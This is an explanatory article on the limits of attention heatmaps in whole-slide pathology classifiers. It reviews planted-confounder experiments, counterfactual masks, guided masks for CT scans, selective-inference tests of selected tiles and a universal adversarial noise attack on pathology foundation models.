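An attention mask can mislead even when the network depends on it, because the weights don't show whether a tile raises or lowers the tumour score. A tile's contribution also depends on its features, so the brightest tile on the map may lower the score.

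A tile's weight also depends on how many other tiles score highly. Suppose every tumour tile scores 5 points more than every normal tile, on slides of 10,000 tiles. If a slide has 10 tumour tiles, each gets about 1.3% of the weight. If it has 5,000, each gets about 0.02%, so the same tumour tile gets 65 times less weight. Heatmaps can hide this difference. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), for example, rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 within each slide, so even a slide of entirely healthy tissue has a tile with the maximum value of 1.

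Finally, the mask may highlight something that accompanies the disease rather than the disease itself. If pathologists had circled tumours in ink before scanning the training slides, a network could learn to detect the ink. *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that bright tiles can be redundant and may not be enough for the prediction, and that the remaining tiles may still be informative.

### Planted confounders

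In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) planted confounders in slides to test whether heatmaps reveal them. They altered tiles from the cancerous slides in CAMELYON16 by writing "Clever Hans" on them, blurring them or drawing a red line like a pen mark. They left the healthy slides unchanged, so a network could learn to recognize the alteration instead of the cancer.

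One series of experiments altered every cancerous slide and varied the share of tiles changed. The other varied the share of cancerous slides that were altered and changed about half the tiles on each. With few exceptions, the AUC rose as the alterations became more common, which confirms that the networks used them. The rise was generally smaller when only some slides were altered, so a few marks on every slide may mislead a network more easily than many marks on a few slides.

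To test the heatmaps, the researchers ran each network on every test slide with and without the alteration. They kept the slides on which the predicted class changed, since the alteration must have affected those predictions. They took the 20% of tiles with the highest weights and checked whether altered tiles were more common among them than on the slide as a whole. The "confounder robustness" is the share of slides that passed this check. They also measured the correlation between the masks with and without the alteration.

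As alterations became more common, more slides passed and the correlation fell, so attention tended to move toward the altered tiles. When few slides had alterations, written words raised the pass rate much more than the other two types of alteration did. Blurring changed the masks a lot, perhaps because the network could get little useful information from blurred tiles.

These results give some support to attention maps, because the researchers knew that the alteration had changed each prediction. But the test was easy to pass. If half of a slide's 1,000 tiles are altered, the slide passes when 101 of the 200 brightest tiles are altered. A pathologist looking at that heatmap would probably not notice a pattern.

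The measure also fails when a confounder covers the whole slide. Altered tiles then make up 100% of both the brightest tiles and the slide, so no slide can pass, even though the paper gives 1 as the ideal score in this case. Heatmaps themselves are limited here, because a difference in staining or scanning can affect every tile, leaving no particular region to mark.

Albuquerque and colleagues also tried a more realistic change. Nuclei vary more in size in breast cancer cells than in normal lymph node cells. The researchers removed the tiles with the largest average nuclei from the cancerous slides, which made the two classes more alike in this respect. The AUC fell further than when they removed the same number of random tiles. The network evidently relied on the removed tiles, but not necessarily on the size of their nuclei, since those tiles probably contained many other signs of cancer.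 This experiment tested only the predictions, not the heatmaps.

### A second mask for opposing evidence

Chraki and colleagues tried to supply the missing sign by training two masks. Both masks weight the same tile vectors, and both weighted averages go to the same classifier. The factual mask produces the network's prediction, and training pushes the counterfactual mask to produce a different one. If $u$ and $u'$ are the two sets of tile scores before the softmax, $F$ gives the resulting class scores and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

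$$L = \text{CE}(F(u), y) + \alpha\, \text{CE}(F(u) - F(u'), y) + \lambda\, D(u, u')$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, applied after a softmax. The first term trains the prediction. The second is small when the factual mask favours the correct class more than the counterfactual mask does. The third penalizes the distance between the two sets of scores, so the counterfactual mask should change the prediction while moving as little attention as possible. The tiles that gain weight should then be evidence against the original prediction.

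The researchers first used bags of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits supported or opposed each label. In the Four Bags task, the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In Adjacent Pairs, it depends on whether the bag contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, such as a 2 and a 3. The table gives the AUPRC, which measures how well a ranking puts the correct items at the top. For the ordinary network, the researchers took low attention as a sign that a digit opposed the label.

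| Source of the ranking | Four Bags, supporting only | Four Bags, supporting and opposing | Adjacent Pairs, supporting only | Adjacent Pairs, supporting and opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.6% | 31.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary attention | 86.8% | 53.1% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary network, one digit at a time | 87.9% | 87.7% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CAR-MIL | 86.8% | 89.7% | 85.7% | 84.6% |

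On Four Bags, the ordinary mask identified supporting digits as well as CAR-MIL did, but it was poor at identifying opposing ones. A low weight means that the network largely ignored a digit, not that it counted the digit as evidence against the label. Running the ordinary network on each digit alone recovered nearly all of the missing information without new training. CAR-MIL had a clearer advantage on Adjacent Pairs, where a digit's role depends on the other digits in the bag.

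On real slides, CAR-MIL's benefit to the heatmaps was small. Measured against experts' tumour outlines in CAMELYON16, the AUPRC rose from 93.2% to 94.8% with one distance measure but fell to 91.7% with another. Classification improved most on harder tasks. For the TP53 mutation, the AUC rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, though each figure varied by about 4 points between runs.

The same comparison included TransMIL, a transformer that mixes information between tiles. It had an AUC of 99.9% on CAMELYON16, as high as any method tested, but its attention had an AUPRC of only 28.2%. Adding a counterfactual mask raised this to 32.6%. A hospital that chose software by accuracy alone could therefore get a very poor map of the tumour.

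Chraki and colleagues also removed highly ranked tiles from correctly classified slides. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, while the ordinary network's did not. For CAR-MIL, however, they ranked the tiles by the difference between the two masks, so the result is better evidence for comparing the masks than for using the factual mask alone.

The counterfactual mask is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. On BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides, its correlation with the factual mask was −0.67 under one distance measure, which makes it closer to a reversal of the factual mask than to a small adjustment. The network doesn't use the counterfactual mask to make its prediction. The mask can show that different weights would have changed the prediction, but not that the network used the opposing evidence to reach it.

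### Guiding the shape of the mask

Another approach is to train the mask toward a shape that suits the anatomy. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, tried this on CT scans, not pathology slides. Each scan is a bag, its cross-sectional images are the instances, and only the scan has a label in training. Their three datasets contained 33,734 head, chest or abdomen scans, with more than 4 million images in total.

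Their method, Normal Guidance, calculates the mean and variance of the image positions under the current mask. It then draws a bell curve $r$ with that mean and variance and adds a penalty for departing from it:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_j r_j \ln\frac{r_j}{a_j}$$

The centre of the curve follows the mask, so it can differ from scan to scan. The researchers compared the method with a much simpler one that puts a narrow bell curve on the middle of every scan without using the images. The table gives the AUC for ranking the images that radiologists marked as abnormal above the other images in the same scan.

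| Mask | Head | Chest | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed curve in the middle | 85.0% | 78.0% | 57.3% |
| Ordinary attention | 73.6% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| Attention with Normal Guidance | 87.1% | 86.6% | 66.3% |
| Model trained with labels for each image | 89.6% | 87.1% | 71.7% |

The fixed curve did better than ordinary attention on all three collections because abnormalities are more common near the middle of a scan. A mask can therefore agree fairly well with experts without depending on the patient's images or explaining a prediction.

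Normal Guidance improved the agreement with experts much further but hardly affected the diagnoses. For head scans, the AUC for the whole scan was 91.9% with ordinary attention, 92.5% with guidance and 92.0% with a plain average. Since the network performed about as well without a learned mask, training could change the mask with little effect on the diagnoses. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that closer agreement with experts does not show that the highlighted images caused the prediction.

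Harvey and colleagues measured agreement only on scans with an abnormality, and they say that what a mask should look like on a healthy scan is an open problem. They also leave pathology slides to future work. A tumour can appear in several separate places on a slide, so a single bell curve would often be the wrong shape. A version with a separate curve for each attention head allows several regions, but they tested it only on positions along a line, not on a two-dimensional slide.

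### Testing the tiles that a network selects

A pathologist might also ask whether a bright tile differs from normal tissue at all. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, developed a test for this. For each bright tile $x$, they find the most similar tiles from healthy slides and take the most central of these as the reference $r$. The test statistic is the distance between the two, scaled by the noise level $\sigma$:

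$$T = \frac{\|x - r\|_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

An ordinary p-value would give the probability of a distance at least this large if the two tiles differed only by noise. But that calculation assumes the researchers chose both tiles before looking at the data. The network selected one tile for its unusual features, which tends to make the distance too large, and the search then selected a reference that resembled that tile, which tends to make the distance too small. In simulations with only normal data, the ordinary test gave too few false alarms when the attention threshold was mild and far too many when it was very strict.

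Selective inference corrects for this by considering only data that would have led to the same choices:

$$p = P(T \geq t \mid \text{same tile selected, same reference selected})$$

Here $t$ is the observed distance. The calculation also fixes the direction of the difference between the tiles, so only one quantity varies and the probability can be computed.

The test was applied to 30 healthy and 9 cancerous CAMELYON16 slides from one hospital. Tiles were selected if their attention scores would have been in the top 5% on separate healthy slides. At a significance level of 5%, the test found a difference for 3.7% of the 297 selected tiles on healthy slides and 57.0% of the 1,962 on cancerous slides. With a standard Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter to allow for many possible choices, it found a difference for only 11.7% of the tiles on cancerous slides.

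On cancerous slides, 43% of the bright tiles did not differ detectably from normal tissue. Some may have contained tumour that the test missed, and others may have been normal, since a cancerous slide usually also contains normal tissue.

A significant result does not show that a tile influenced the diagnosis. A tile with a pen mark also differs from normal tissue and could easily test as significant. This network also applies a sigmoid to the tile scores before the softmax, so no tile can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. A bright, significant tile may therefore have contributed little more than a dark one.

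The test also allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for each tile. The cancerous slides had about 218 selected tiles each, so about 11 per slide would trigger false alarms if all of them were normal. Hashimoto and colleagues used only slides with large metastases, and their calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every feature. Small tumours and slides from other hospitals could give different results.

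### One noise pattern for many models

Most of these systems get their tile vectors from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that many classifiers can share. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a single noise pattern that would damage the vectors for almost any tile. They used a form of PGD to make the vectors of the altered tiles as different as possible from the originals. The pattern could change each pixel by up to 20 of 255 brightness levels, 2.5 times the common limit of 8. Computing the pattern from 900 tiles took about 13 minutes on one workstation.

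The researchers tested the pattern on new tiles of bowel tissue in nine classes. Accuracy fell to 12.27%, close to guessing, with UNI2-h, the foundation model they had used to compute the pattern. It also fell from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath, though neither model was used in the attack. Random noise with the same limit had almost no effect. On tiles from a different collection with six tumour types, accuracy fell by about 20%.

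The attack damaged the features themselves. The feature vectors for different tissues had formed separate clusters, but the attack merged these clusters, and a simple classifier could no longer tell the tissues apart.

Wang and colleagues also show "attention maps" that become scattered under attack. These maps display the similarity between a foundation model's summary vector and its vectors for small areas of tissue. They are not the weights that a MIL network uses to pool tiles, and the researchers did not test any whole-slide classifier. They expect such classifiers to fail too, and this is likely, since the classifiers depend on the same vectors. It is unknown whether a wrong diagnosis would come with a normal-looking heatmap or a visibly disturbed one. If the tile vectors became nearly identical, their attention weights would too, and rescaling those weights within the slide could turn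 tiny differences into a convincing pattern of bright and dark areas.

### What a pathologist can infer

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal validity, which is close to faithfulness, from causability, which is close to plausibility. A pathologist can judge causability by looking at the tissue, but testing causal validity requires rerunning the network with the highlighted region changed.

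Testing a heatmap by removing regions is easier with tiles than with an ordinary photograph. Painting over part of an image creates something that does not look like tissue, and Innani and colleagues warn that this can distort the result. A MIL network accepts any number of tiles, so a laboratory can leave some out instead. Running the network without the bright tiles shows whether they are necessary for the prediction, and running it with only those tiles shows whether they are sufficient. *GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention-based methods failed tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

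Without such runs, a bright tile shows only that the network gave its features more weight than those of other tiles on the slide. The tile may support the diagnosis or count against it. The map also doesn't identify the relevant property of the tissue, as *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) points out. If the brightest tiles show ink or the edge of the slide, the pathologist has good reason to distrust the result and ask for a run without those tiles. If they show tumour, the pathologist's own examination of the cells is much stronger evidence of cancer than the tiles' brightness.

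A system that produces sensible heatmaps must also be tested for accuracy on patients from other hospitals. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), that considered requirements for AI tests that analyse tissue. The panel rated three requirements as essential: reliable reference diagnoses, good performance, and performance in new settings. It rated explainability as only recommended.

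Dark areas of the map need the most caution, because they may contain tumour that the network did not recognize, or tumour that received little weight because other tumour tiles received more. A pathologist who checks only the bright areas will catch the network's false alarms but miss any cancer elsewhere. Pathologists can therefore use the map to decide where to look first, but not to justify skipping the rest of the slide.
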